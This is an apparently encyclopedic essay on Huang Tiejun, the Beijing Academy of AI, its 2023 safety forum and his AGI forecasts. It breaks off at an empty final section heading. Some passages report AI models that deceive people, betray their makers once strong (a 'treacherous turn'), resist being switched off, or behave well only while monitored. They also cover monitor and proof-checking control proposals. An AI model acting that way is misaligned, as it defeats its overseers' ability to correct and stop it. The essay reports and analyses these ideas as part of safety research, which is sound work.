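# Huang Tiejun on when AGI will arrive and whether people can control it

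## Huang Tiejun, the Beijing Academy of AI and the 2023 conference

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军, born in 1970) is a Chinese computer scientist. He teaches at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a state-backed non-profit laboratory that he ran for its first five years. Since 2015 he has written and spoken about machines that might match the human brain, predicted when they would arrive, and doubted that people could control machines smarter than themselves.

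Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the wide range of mental tasks that people can do. A program that only plays Go does not qualify, however well it plays. Huang sometimes mentions a stricter sense, in which the machine must also be aware of itself. Superhuman AI exceeds people across most or all mental abilities. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system, and it can happen with a system that is not superhuman. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of the field in China, argued in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks whose intelligence was still rudimentary, according to Logogram's essay on three Chinese researchers, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Several speakers in Beijing in 2023 worried about the harder question of whether people could keep control of a superhuman system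 at all.

### Huang and the academy

Huang's engineering degrees are in computer applications, industrial automation and pattern recognition, the last a 1998 doctorate from what is now Huazhong University of Science and Technology. His laboratory's biography page, Peking University's *Tiejun Huang*, lists his research interests as visual information processing and brain-inspired intelligence, which is the attempt to build intelligence by copying the structure and signalling of biological brains. This background bears on his forecasts. Someone who hopes to copy the brain's machinery needs no theory of how intelligence works, only good enough measurements and hardware, and can try to predict when those will be available.

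Huang became the academy's first head on 14 November 2018. China's science minister and Beijing's mayor attended the launch, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). English sources translate his title, 院长, as dean, director or president. He held the post until February 2024, when Wang Zhongyuan, a former vice-president of the video company Kuaishou, took over, according to labindex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*.

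The start of Huang's chairmanship is harder to date. labindex, an online index of AI laboratories, lists him as board chairman and former director, but also lists Zhang Hongjiang, the academy's founding chairman, as chairman. Huang was certainly chairman by June 2026, when reporters interviewed him at that year's BAAI Conference for 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026). 新浪财经's *北大教授黄铁军：控制AI不现实，人类与智能体应在“理性世界”中共存* (2026) reported that he had told the audience a day before the interview that "control" was probably not a realistic word for AI. So in June 2023 Huang spoke as the academy's working director.

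Beijing's science and technology commission and Haidian District launched the academy, according to the Beijing Municipal Government, and its founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. Sarah Zheng wrote in Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023) that the science ministry and the local government both support it. *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, described it as a private non-profit, which is hard to reconcile with its government origins. In 2019 the academy promised to support 100 scientists a year until 2021, each with more than 500,000 yuan (about $74,800) annually, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019).

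The academy takes up research before it is profitable. Huang described its task as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do" in a 2025 interview, which his laboratory summarised in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025). The academy was building large language models in 2021, early by Chinese standards, under the name WuDao. *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校？* (2026), a video report from the newspaper 新京报 (the Beijing News), credits the academy with incubating Zhipu, ModelBest and the company behind the chatbot Kimi. It also describes the academy's turn in 2026 to world models, which learn to predict how physical surroundings change, and repeats its nickname, the Whampoa Academy of Chinese AI, after the military school that trained many of the country's commanders in the 1920s.

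All this gives the academy's head an audience, including among officials. Logogram argues that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi Jinping. Prominent scientists help to frame questions the leadership has not settled, and until it does they have considerable room to speak. But prudent people avoid contradicting party guidelines, and some may repeat a message because they were told to. Still, Logogram doubts that the talk of AI risk is a show for foreigners, since most of it happens in Chinese, before Chinese audiences, with no promotion in English. That inference seems sound for Huang's Chinese speeches and articles, but it is weaker for the 2023 conference, where many of the famous speakers were foreign and the English-language press was paying attention.

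### The conference of June 2023

The academy has held a conference every year since 2019, and ethics was a subject from the start. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* describes discussions of AI ethics and governance alongside the technical talks, with a vice-minister and a vice-mayor on the opening programme. In 2023, catastrophic risk became more prominent and the guest list changed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and GPT-4 in March. That month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had also published an open letter, which Huang signed, asking for a six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

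The meeting ran on 9 and 10 June in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023); China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) gives 11 June as the last day. More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part, some of them online. A deputy mayor and Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening. Wu later led China's delegation to that year's Bletchley AI summit in Britain, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*.

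The forum on "safety and alignment" was one part of a broader conference. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. Elsewhere, researchers behind well-known language models explained their methods, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney talked about its future, and there was a track on the life sciences. Huang used his main slot, right after the opening ceremony, to launch WuDao 3.0, a family of models that included the Aquila language models, with 7 and 33 billion parameters, and a testing platform called FlagEval. The academy made the models open source, and Huang argued that no single institution or company should monopolise the technology.

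Giving models away is somewhat at odds with hosting people who fear them. Max Tegmark, a guest at the conference, warned there that if researchers solve alignment and then make very powerful AI widely available, a terrorist could use it. But the practical conflict in 2023 was small. Tegmark said the pause would leave almost everything discussed at the conference untouched and would mainly bind a few Western companies.

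### What the visitors argued

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened the safety forum by video on 10 June. He predicted that within a decade AGI systems might exceed human expertise in nearly every domain, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of the world cooperating to manage a dangerous technology. According to Synced, Altman wanted countries to agree on common norms through an inclusive process and to build trust verifiably in one another's safety work. He also appealed directly to the audience, saying that China has some of the best AI talent in the world and that alignment is hard enough to need it.

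Altman was making this request when ChatGPT was not available in China and, as Zheng pointed out, he had only just clashed with European regulators after saying that OpenAI could leave the EU over its proposed AI law. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, raised a different doubt. He told the Global Times that geopolitical tension would make an international rule hard to form, though some cooperation might be possible in particular areas.

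Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told the conference that AI could greatly improve life everywhere or destroy civilisation, and called on governments to regulate it. In a dialogue with Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, he said that GPT-4 does not really answer questions because it does not understand the world, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). His most pressing worry was the apparently unrestrained competition between technology companies. This is consistent with his criticism of GPT-4, because the danger of such a race lies in the systems it may produce next.

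Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google, gave the closing talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence". A network on a digital computer stores what it has learned as numbers that any suitable machine can run, so the knowledge can be kept even if the hardware fails. In what Hinton calls mortal computation, the network learns to use the quirks of one particular piece of analogue hardware. This would use far less energy, but the knowledge is lost when that hardware fails. Hinton had been working on mortal computation, including a way to train such networks, but came away thinking that artificial networks may soon surpass biological ones.

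Hinton expected such systems to become very good at deceiving people, which would let them get people to act on their behalf. He knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controls a much more intelligent one. He offered some comfort, saying that machines built by people might lack the aggressive goals that primates evolved. He had no solution and hoped that younger researchers would find one.

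Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had come in person to give a talk called "Keep AI under control". He repeated what he called an old argument for worry, that humans drove less intelligent species to extinction because those species had different goals and could not stop us. The urgency was new, since AI that can do AI research might improve itself very fast. He told his hosts that the contest between East and West was a "suicide race", in which it does not matter who first builds a superintelligence that nobody controls. When Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua asked him to compare governments, Tegmark ranked China first on regulating AI so far, Europe second and the United States third.

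Most of Tegmark's talk, which 品玩's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023) reproduces in a rough transcript, proposed mechanistic interpretability as a remedy. This is the study of how a trained network does what it does, neuron by neuron. His most ambitious version is to train a network, extract the knowledge it has found, rewrite that knowledge as ordinary code, and run the code only if it comes with a proof that it will behave safely. The proof may be far too long for a person to write, but a superhuman machine could write it, and people could check it with a program short enough to understand completely. This is a real answer to Hinton's point about the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But it requires somebody to state exactly what the machine must not do, which may be the harder part.

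Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the dissenter. He had spoken by video just before Tegmark. LeCun thought that AI was nowhere near human level, and gave a mathematical reason to distrust the models people were excited about, which write by predicting one token, or piece of text, at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, and that errors are independent. Then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1 per cent of the time.

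The argument's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent and never corrected later. The formula doesn't apply to a model that detects a wrong step and revises it, as reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, often do. LeCun also predicted that within five years, by June 2028, nobody in their right mind would be using models of this kind. So far, that looks unlikely to come true.

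In their place, LeCun proposed a system with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a set of cost functions, which score those results. The machine picks the actions with the lowest cost. He argued that if safety is written into the cost functions, the machine will not aim to take over. He said that careful engineering could remove the risk, not that there was no risk. He compared the demand for safety guarantees to asking an engineer in 1930, before anyone had built a turbojet, whether turbojets could be reliable.

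LeCun disagreed with the others less than it sounded. He agreed that people should be scared if superintelligence turned out to be a next-token predictor, because such systems are not controllable. His optimism therefore depends on a different design prevailing and on its costs being right. Zhu Jun of Tsinghua pressed him on the costs, asking what would happen if the cost module did not work as specified. LeCun replied that engineers would have to train some of the costs from ratings of the machine's output, much as they train reward models for chatbots. But a trained cost is only an estimate of what people want, so a machine that reliably minimises it is only as safe as the estimate is good. LeCun answered that a single mistake would not let AI escape, and that engineers would have many chances to get the design right before deployment. Hinton and Tegmark were much less sure that there would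 be second chances, and I think that difference explains most of the dispute.

### Safety at the academy in 2024

In March 2024 the academy helped safety researchers draft a common position. It was the partner for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting in Beijing hosted by the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research group FAR.AI. Hinton and Yao took part, as did Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants called for red lines in AI development, meaning limits that no developer should cross.

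ChinaTalk reported that Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman, helped draft the statement, as did Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises China's State Council. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Zhang as a signatory of the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice.

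## Published arguments: the 2015 essay and the 2021 paper

Huang was writing about superhuman machines years before the academy helped with the 2024 statement. On 7 January 2015, 中华读书报 (China Reading Weekly) published his essay on whether people could make a "super brain", his term for a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. In 2021, he and six co-authors published a paper on the security risks of AGI. Both texts discuss much the same kind of machine, but the essay's tone is mostly hopeful and the paper's is mostly worried.

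### The super brain

According to Logogram's summary of his 2015 essay, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to approximating the brain, either in physical hardware or in simulation, and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans.

Huang, Yu and Liu (2019) give more of the reasoning in a later review, *Brain-like Machine*. They count about 100 billion neurons in the human brain, of several hundred types, with around 100 trillion connections between them. This is a large but finite physical structure, and neuroscientists have ways to measure what individual neurons and connections do. That is a good argument that copying the brain is possible in principle, but it assumes that intelligence depends on neurons and their connections, and not on finer chemistry that the copy would leave out.

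Huang also had reasons to expect a machine copy of the brain to outperform the original, starting with the hardware. Sensors can be more precise than sense organs, and electronic components can in principle be smaller and faster than neurons. Huang's own university, Peking University, later produced a chip that imitates the retina, fires up to 40,000 times a second and can read the lettering on a spinning blade. A primate's retinal cells fire at most a few tens of times a second on average. But faster sensing does not imply faster thinking, and speed helps only once the machine is doing the right computation.

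Another advantage of machines is that they can learn from records accumulated over many lifetimes, while each person has to learn from scratch. Machines might also run continuously and indefinitely, and cooperate at any scale. People cooperate in large numbers too, but mostly through speech and writing, which are slow ways to pass on what a brain has learned.

In 2015, Huang expected AGI to be analogue, which would make these last advantages hard to achieve. As with Hinton's mortal computation, such a machine couldn't easily pass its knowledge on to new hardware or to a million copies. A mixed design may avoid this problem. IBM's TrueNorth chip imitates a million neurons but stores the state of their connections in ordinary digital memory, so that state can be copied to another chip.

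Self-improvement matters most for the question of control. A series of machines, each designing a better one, might or might not become far more capable than people. Suppose the first redesign adds a gain *g*, and each later redesign adds *r* times the gain before it. If *r* is below 1, the total gain never exceeds *g*/(1 − *r*), so at *r* = 0.5 it levels off at twice the first gain. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Listing self-improvement among the advantages of machines doesn't establish whether *r* is below 1.

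Huang still hoped for a good outcome. He thought a super brain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and could help them go beyond their physical limits and merge into its "even more magnificent" evolution. He admitted he might be too optimistic, writing that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen." He ended by quoting, in classical Chinese, Alan Turing's line that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty to do.

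Nothing in the list of advantages supports this hope, since better sensors and more data don't make a machine generous. Even in the hopeful version, people are not in charge, because they merge into a process that the machine leads. So in 2015 Huang could expect people to lose control and still regard the result as good.

### Copying first and understanding later

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, list five theoretical routes to general AI. The most common is to understand intelligence and write algorithms that reproduce it. Huang's route is to reverse-engineer the brain, on the assumption that intelligence will emerge from the copy. The other three are to rerun something like natural selection at high speed, build a kind of intelligence not modeled on humans, and connect people to computers through brain interfaces.

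In the 2019 review, Huang and colleagues propose copying the brain's structure first, then training the machine until it functions like a brain, and trying to understand it last. Many people suppose that engineers must understand intelligence before they can make it, but the review argues that this would require solving a harder problem first. It cites deep learning as a precedent, since it worked well before anyone could explain why. Huang had already made this case on his own in 2017, citing the first aeroplane.

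What would the copy consist of? In an ordinary artificial network, a neuron adds up numbers and passes on another number. Biological neurons send brief electrical pulses, and the timing of the pulses carries information. The simplest model in the review treats a neuron as a leaky container of charge:

τ · d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*_rest) + *R* · *I*(*t*)

Here *u* is the neuron's voltage, *u*_rest its resting voltage, *I* the incoming current, *R* the resistance, and τ a constant that sets how slowly the charge leaks away. Incoming pulses push *u* up, and without them it drifts back to *u*_rest. When *u* crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and resets.

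Even with this crude model, the review estimates that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 100 machines like Sunway TaihuLight, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers, which is why Huang wanted new hardware. The largest purpose-built system the review describes, Manchester's SpiNNaker, has over a million small processors and could in theory simulate 1 to 10 billion simple neurons, or 1 to 10 per cent of a human brain. The review predicted that in about 20 years neuroscientists would finish a fine map of the brain and engineers would develop suitable components.

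A more speculative reason for the hardware is the review's suggestion that brains exceed Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of computation. Its example is that people can see that 1 and the endless binary fraction 0.1111… are equal in the limit, while a Turing machine treats them as different numbers. I don't find this convincing, because a computer can prove the equality by reasoning about the symbols, as people do, without writing out endless digits. The review leaves open whether the authors' own machine could do anything that a Turing machine cannot.

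In practice, a map of the brain may not be enough to reproduce what it does. In 1986 biologists published the wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons, and decades later they were still struggling to reproduce the worm's behaviour from it. Under the review's approach, training could presumably supply what the map leaves out, but the makers would then no longer know exactly what they had made. If understanding comes last, people will be running a machine with brain-like abilities for some time before anyone understands it.

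### The 2021 paper

That problem comes first in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Huang is the sixth of its seven authors. The seven-page paper came out of a consulting project for the Chinese Academy of Engineering. It cites four earlier works by Huang, three of which he wrote alone, so his influence is clear. But the only opinion in it that can safely be attributed to him is one taken from his 2018 note, that humanity won't remain satisfied with weak AI and nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence. Huang's note followed one by the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua, whom the paper cites for the opposite view, that researchers should not actively pursue AGI.

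The paper names three sources of risk. The first is that people cannot interpret the model. If nobody can explain how a system works, people can't rule out that something else has affected its objective. The paper's example is a medical system running on a brain-like computer. Doctors could measure how often its diagnoses were right, but they wouldn't know which factors it had used or whether noise in its pulses had changed the answer.

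The second source of risk is unreliable algorithms and hardware. A European rocket failed because a number was too large for the hardware to hold, and a wrong assumption contributed to the Wall Street "flash crash". The authors also expect hackers to attack AGI once it is in wide use.

The third source is autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. People may design an AGI's first version and the rules for its development. But the AGI could then write better rules, improve itself repeatedly, and develop in ways people can no longer follow.

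Liu and colleagues propose to assess these risks by capability, motivation and behaviour. For capability, they borrow an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human skills are a landscape and a rising sea covers those that computers have mastered. The critical point comes when computers master the design of AI itself. For motivation, they worry about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI obeys while it is weak but stops once it is strong.

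I think the brief discussion of behaviour is the best part of the paper. It treats people as principals and the AGI as their agent, like an owner and a hired manager. The agent knows more than the principal and can behave differently in different situations, so good behaviour in early tests is weak evidence of how the system will behave later.

For the research stage, the paper proposes making models interpretable, constraining their values, and standardising designs, training methods, datasets and security requirements. To constrain values, it describes one network that holds the system's values and guides a second network that chooses actions. The value network would be too complicated to restrict directly, so people would add explicit rules to the action network and check each action against them. A separate monitor would analyse behaviour over time and interrupt the system if it went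 wrong. This would help catch harmful plans made of harmless-looking steps, although a system that can behave well during a test might also do so while it is being monitored.

In deployment, the authors want developers to guard against deepfakes, design errors and malicious components from third parties, and to choose an AGI's motives before it becomes too capable. They take four ways of choosing motives from Bostrom:

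- specify the rules or goals directly;
- give the system modest ambitions, so that it limits itself;
- start with an agent whose motives are acceptable and make it more intelligent;
- specify a process by which the system works out the right standard.

They see problems with several of these. A machine told to make people smile, for instance, might stimulate their facial muscles, and an agent that starts with good motives may not keep them as its intelligence grows. They also recommend international cooperation and training more specialists, and say that Chinese researchers and companies pay too little attention to AGI security.

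### Consciousness and values

Logogram finds the paper meandering and in places confused. The main example is its use of "consciousness", which is what makes an AGI escape human control in the account of risks, but something to develop through meta-learning (learning how to learn) in the research proposals. Logogram suggests that in the proposals the word refers to the mental structure that lets people learn from few examples. It also doubts the paper's claim that meta-learning would make models easier to interpret, since a general learning mechanism might be more abstract and harder to read than many specialised ones.

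The paper's use of "consciousness" is partly defensible, because in the passages about danger the word makes good sense as shorthand for a system that understands its own situation and pursues goals of its own. Logogram reads Zhang Bo's phrase "subjective consciousness" in much the same way. The term in the paper's Chinese title, 强人工智能 or "strong AI", makes it easy to confuse consciousness with broad ability, because philosophers use "strong AI" for the claim that a machine could really have a mind. Hannas and colleagues complain that discussions of AGI often bring in consciousness and morality when the real subject is broad ability.

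But this defence doesn't justify the research programme. If the dangerous kind of consciousness is what removes human control, the authors needed to explain why developing "consciousness similar to that of human beings" wouldn't produce it. They also conclude that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, which is hard to reconcile with building it on learning to learn.

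Logogram's other complaint is that the paper's discussion of how to instil values reads like a ramble of related thoughts. The paper calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible route. These generate candidate rules at random, score them, and keep the best. It adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, could let an agent accumulate values. But the next paragraph says that reproducing the process that gave people their values would be extremely difficult, and that only whole-brain emulation, a working copy of an entire brain, could do it.

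A kinder reading is that these are two different aims, since searching for rules that score well is feasible but the full set of human values can't be recreated without copying a brain. That removes the contradiction but leaves a gap in the proposal. Someone has to write the scoring function, and the paper's own example of the smiling faces shows how a system can score well without doing what was intended.

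### From smarter to uncontrollable

Huang's later warnings depend on a step from "smarter than us" to "not controllable by us". Written out, the argument is roughly:

1. The machine is better than people at every mental task, including predicting and persuading them.
2. The machine is trying to do something that people would want to stop.
3. So people will probably fail to stop it.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the second premise. A machine could be far more capable than its owners and still have no aim that conflicts with theirs, or it could want them to correct it. LeCun was essentially counting on this in 2023.

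The 2015 essay argues for the first premise but leaves the second open with the phrase "angels or devils". The 2021 paper goes further on the second premise but mostly assumes it. The paper says it is reasonable to suppose that a superintelligence may betray people, and treats consciousness as what would make this possible. But consciousness isn't necessary. The machine that stimulates facial muscles needs only a badly stated goal and enough ability to resist interference. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the paper cites repeatedly, makes the more general argument that a machine with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

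The paper makes a better argument than the essay, but for a weaker conclusion. If people can't read a system's objective from its internals, and can't infer it from tests because the system may behave differently later, they can't know that they will keep control. This argument doesn't depend on any assumption about the machine's goals. It is enough to show that building such a machine would be reckless, but not that control is impossible, and better interpretability would weaken it.

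Hinton's hope that machines might lack primate aggression may not hold for a faithful copy of a brain, and the 2021 paper says that an AGI could have biological instincts. The paper presents whole-brain emulation as the only way to reproduce human values, and cites Huang's 2015 essay for the method. Yet such a copy could also have a person's wish to survive and dislike of taking orders, which would supply the argument's second premise.

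## The dates Huang has given for AGI, checked against events

Copying a brain is mostly a matter of measurement and hardware, so Huang could predict dates for it. He has given several since 2015, and in 2026 he said that AGI partly exists already.

| Year | What Huang said | Date it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | People will know whether machines can surpass them | 2025 |
| 2015 | AGI on analogue hardware | about 2045 |
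| 2019 | A machine with a structure close to the brain's and far better performance | about 2039 |
| 2024 | AI that perceives as people do, can do anything they can, and is orders of magnitude faster | about 2044 |
| 2026 | AGI exists "to a certain extent" | already |

Logogram is the source for both 2015 forecasts and the 2024 one. The 2025 date comes from the essay in China Reading Weekly, where Huang based it on exponential trends in technology. Logogram gives the 2045 date without quoting Huang. It translates the 2024 forecast but doesn't name the occasion, so Huang may or may not have made it at that June's BAAI Conference. The 2019 forecast is in the abstract of *Brain-like Machine*, a review Huang wrote with colleagues. The 2026 statement comes from an interview with the Chinese science outlet 知识分子 (The Intellectual), which Geopolitechs published in English as *BAAI Chairman Huang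 Tiejun*.

### Thirty years, then twenty

Huang's 2015 forecast of thirty years gives 2045, and the 2024 forecast of twenty years gives 2044. Between the two forecasts, language models went from a research topic to products with hundreds of millions of users, while Huang's date moved one year earlier. Even that change means little if "20 years" covers anything from 15 to 25, because the 2024 forecast then runs from 2039 to 2049, a range that also includes the 2019 forecast.

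The date could reasonably stay the same after ChatGPT, because the 2019 forecast depended on brain maps and brain-like components, and ChatGPT's success is hardly evidence about how fast anyone can trace neurons. In 2024 Huang said 20 years, close to the 21 that a forecaster still expecting a copied brain in 2045 would have given.

A less flattering explanation is that 20 years is a comfortable number. Huang gave it in 2019 and again in 2024, when five of the first 20 years had gone. Repeating an estimate is defensible for an event with the same chance *h* of happening each year, such as a lucky discovery. The median wait is 20 years when (1 − *h*)^20 = 0.5, which makes *h* about 3.4 per cent. If a decade passes without the event, the median remaining wait is still 20 years. But when an event depends on steady progress in measurement and hardware, the estimate should fall over time because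 the remaining work should shrink.

The forecasts may also be about different things. In Logogram's translation, Huang's 2024 sentence doesn't mention AGI. It describes a machine that can do everything people can do, only much faster, which is closer to superhuman AI. If Huang was referring to ordinary human-level ability in his 2015 forecast, then in 2024 he was predicting a more capable machine by the same date, and had in effect become more optimistic about progress.

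The date 2045 was not unusual either. *智能机器人会超越人类吗* (2015), an article that the journal 科技导报 reprinted from the newspaper 文汇报, opens with a prediction from the cover of the Chinese edition of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* that computers will surpass people in 2045. Kurzweil, an American inventor, argued that more advanced societies advance faster, so that progress in 2000 was already five times as fast as the twentieth-century average. Huang similarly appeals to exponential trends, so his agreement with Kurzweil shouldn't count as an independent estimate.

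Chen Zifu, then a doctoral student in the history of science, was more cautious in the article, and thought that working out most of the brain's principles could take decades or even a century. According to the article, Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project, said in 2009 that he could build a full model of the human brain within ten years. By 2015 his laboratory had simulated a single unit of rodent cortex, but it had not built the full model by the end of 2019.

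### From copying the brain to predicting tokens

By 2026 Huang no longer tied AGI to copying the brain. He told The Intellectual that in 2018, the year of the first GPT, people had found a path that works. That path is to train a Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to predict the next token. The choice of 2018 is partly hindsight, since in his 2019 review he was still looking to brain-like hardware.

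For each token *x*_t in a sequence, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, given the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*_t | *x*_1, …, *x*_(t−1))

A token that the model gave a 50 per cent chance of coming next adds about 0.7 to this total, and one that it gave a 1 per cent chance adds about 4.6. So the total is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually comes next.

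Doing this well takes more than counting which words occur together. Earlier methods gave each word one position in a mathematical space, and that position hardly changed from sentence to sentence. A Transformer can relate any token in the sequence to any other. Huang's example is the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, where clues and foreshadowing connect dozens of chapters. He thinks every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future, as an animal does when it decides whether to flee. He therefore expects the method to work far beyond language.

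The academy tested this belief with Emu3, a model that turns text, images and video into tokens and predicts them all in the same way. Most image and video generators instead use diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. A paper in *Nature* in February 2026 reported that Emu3 performed about as well as leading specialised systems at perception and generation, according to Geopolitechs. Huang added that a version trained to produce robot actions did as well as purpose-built models on CALVIN, a test of long manipulation tasks. These results are good evidence that one method can handle several kinds of data, but much weaker evidence for his view that no other general route exists, because Emu3 was mostly compared with specialised systems.

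Huang's philosophy has changed less than his proposed route to AGI. He still expects understanding to come last, as in the 2019 review, and still cites the aeroplane, which flew before anyone had a mature theory of aerodynamics. But he now expects the Transformer to supply the structure and data to shape it, so a map of the brain is no longer needed.

That matters for the date because mapping a brain is slow. Researchers published the wiring of the roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. The number of neurons mapped therefore doubled every 4.3 years on average. At that pace, a map of the human brain's 100 billion neurons would arrive after 2100. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and better microscopes and software could speed up the work enormously, but they would have to do so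 for 2039 or 2045 to be realistic.

A second route to AGI can bring its date forward but can't delay it, because AGI arrives with whichever comes first, a copied brain or a token predictor of equal ability. The academy completed the published Emu3 work in 2024, so Huang probably had token prediction in mind when he made that year's forecast. For the date to stay near 2045, he must have expected token prediction to take about as long as copying a brain, been describing a more demanding machine, or not recalculated the date.

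The new route could take that long, because experimental data arrives only as fast as people or machines can run experiments. Huang concedes that language data is running out, but denies that scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data, computing power and parameters, are near their end. He argues that the physical world is infinitely complex, and that models have barely begun to learn from molecular measurements, or from what distinguishes a concrete wall from a glass one. That suggests models have plenty left to learn, but not that they will learn it quickly. If a model's avoidable error shrinks in proportion to *D*^(−0.25), where *D* is the amount of data, halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

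### AGI "to a certain extent"

Huang acknowledges that whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. He thinks today's models can pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge who converses with one cannot tell it from a person. He also thinks we already have AGI in the broad sense. In the stricter sense, which requires self-awareness, he thinks it has not arrived, or that the question is at least open.

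Huang's claim that the strict sense is the original one, from the late 1990s, is doubtful. Mark Gubrud, who used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, wrote that such systems need not be conscious. Huang's looser definition is therefore not a recent weakening of the term, and it has the advantage of being testable.

His 2026 statement doesn't contradict the 2024 forecast, because it uses a lower standard for AGI. A model can outperform many people at many tasks and still fail at something most adults find easy, whereas the machine in the 2024 forecast can do anything people can. In the 2015 article, the historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan said predictions for the step from strong AI to superhuman AI ranged from two to 30 years. Counted from 2026, that range is 2028 to 2056, so someone could believe that AGI is partly here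 and still expect the 2024 machine in 2044.

The interviewer objected that a system nobody can explain might not count as general intelligence. Huang called this a bookish attitude, and he is right that a system can have an ability even if nobody understands how it works. A better objection follows from his own remarks on measurement. He told the interviewer that intelligence is infinitely complex and that any finite test shows only a small part of it. If so, passing tests cannot establish full generality, and "to a certain extent" would fit almost any broadly useful model.

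Other people see the same abilities but don't call them AGI. *大模型及其发展趋势*, an undated text from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, also says ChatGPT has passed the Turing test, but puts true AGI ten or even twenty years away.

### Scoring the forecasts

Only the 2025 forecast has reached its date, and it is too vague to score because the result depends on what "surpass" means. If it means surpassing humans in some important respects, machines had already done so before 2025. They surpassed the best human chess player in 1997, and Huang himself pointed out in 2023 that language models had more general knowledge than any individual. People were still arguing at the end of 2025 about whether machines had surpassed humans across the board, so on that reading the forecast failed.

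The 2045 forecast looks too late, at least for mental work. Today's models write software, prove new theorems and answer expert questions in most fields. By the definition Huang used in 2026, AGI arrived about 19 years before his date, on ordinary digital chips rather than the analogue hardware he had expected. The forecast could still be right only if he meant a copied brain or a self-aware machine.

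The deadline in the 2019 forecast is still 13 years away. The forecast requires both a structure close to the brain's and performance far beyond it. A language model that outperformed everyone at everything would meet only the second condition, so rapid progress in today's AI does little to support the forecast.

People can check only some parts of the 2024 forecast. The prediction about speed adds little, because Huang has said elsewhere that AI already runs thousands of times faster than people. Perceiving the world "like humans" could mean recognising objects as accurately as people do or having experiences like theirs, and there is no agreed test for the second. But the claim that machines will be able to do anything people can do is bold, because a single ordinary job that no machine can do in 2044 would refute it. If manual jobs count, the forecast also depends on robots, which have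 advanced more slowly than language models.

Zhang Yaqin, who heads the Tsinghua institute and had questioned Tegmark at the 2023 conference, made a forecast that will be easier to check along the way. Zhang (2024), in *人工智能发展的一些观点*, expected AGI within 15 to 20 years, or between 2039 and 2044. He split it into stages, each ending when AI passes a "new Turing test":

- within 5 years, understanding and generating language, images, sound and video;
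- within 10 years, understanding physical surroundings and acting in them;
- within 20 years, connecting models to living bodies and brains.

The first stage, due by June 2029, covers much of what Huang counted as AGI in 2026. The last stage goes beyond the usual meaning of AGI, since a machine could do every mental task a person can without any link to a living body. So the two men's final dates are close partly because both describe something more ambitious than general intelligence. Zhang also made near-term predictions, such as that driverless cars would match experienced drivers in a large, complicated city in 2025. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in San Francisco and Wuhan by then, so that prediction was at least roughly right.

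Huang and Zhang disagree about the route to AGI. Zhang agreed that tokens and scaling laws were at the core of large models, but thought that new technology might replace Transformers, diffusion and autoregressive methods within five years, partly because these methods use so much more energy than a brain. Huang thinks the autoregressive route is the only universal one. If another method has replaced it by mid-2029, Huang will have been wrong about that, though AGI could still arrive by either man's date.

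## Warnings about control, and how they were received

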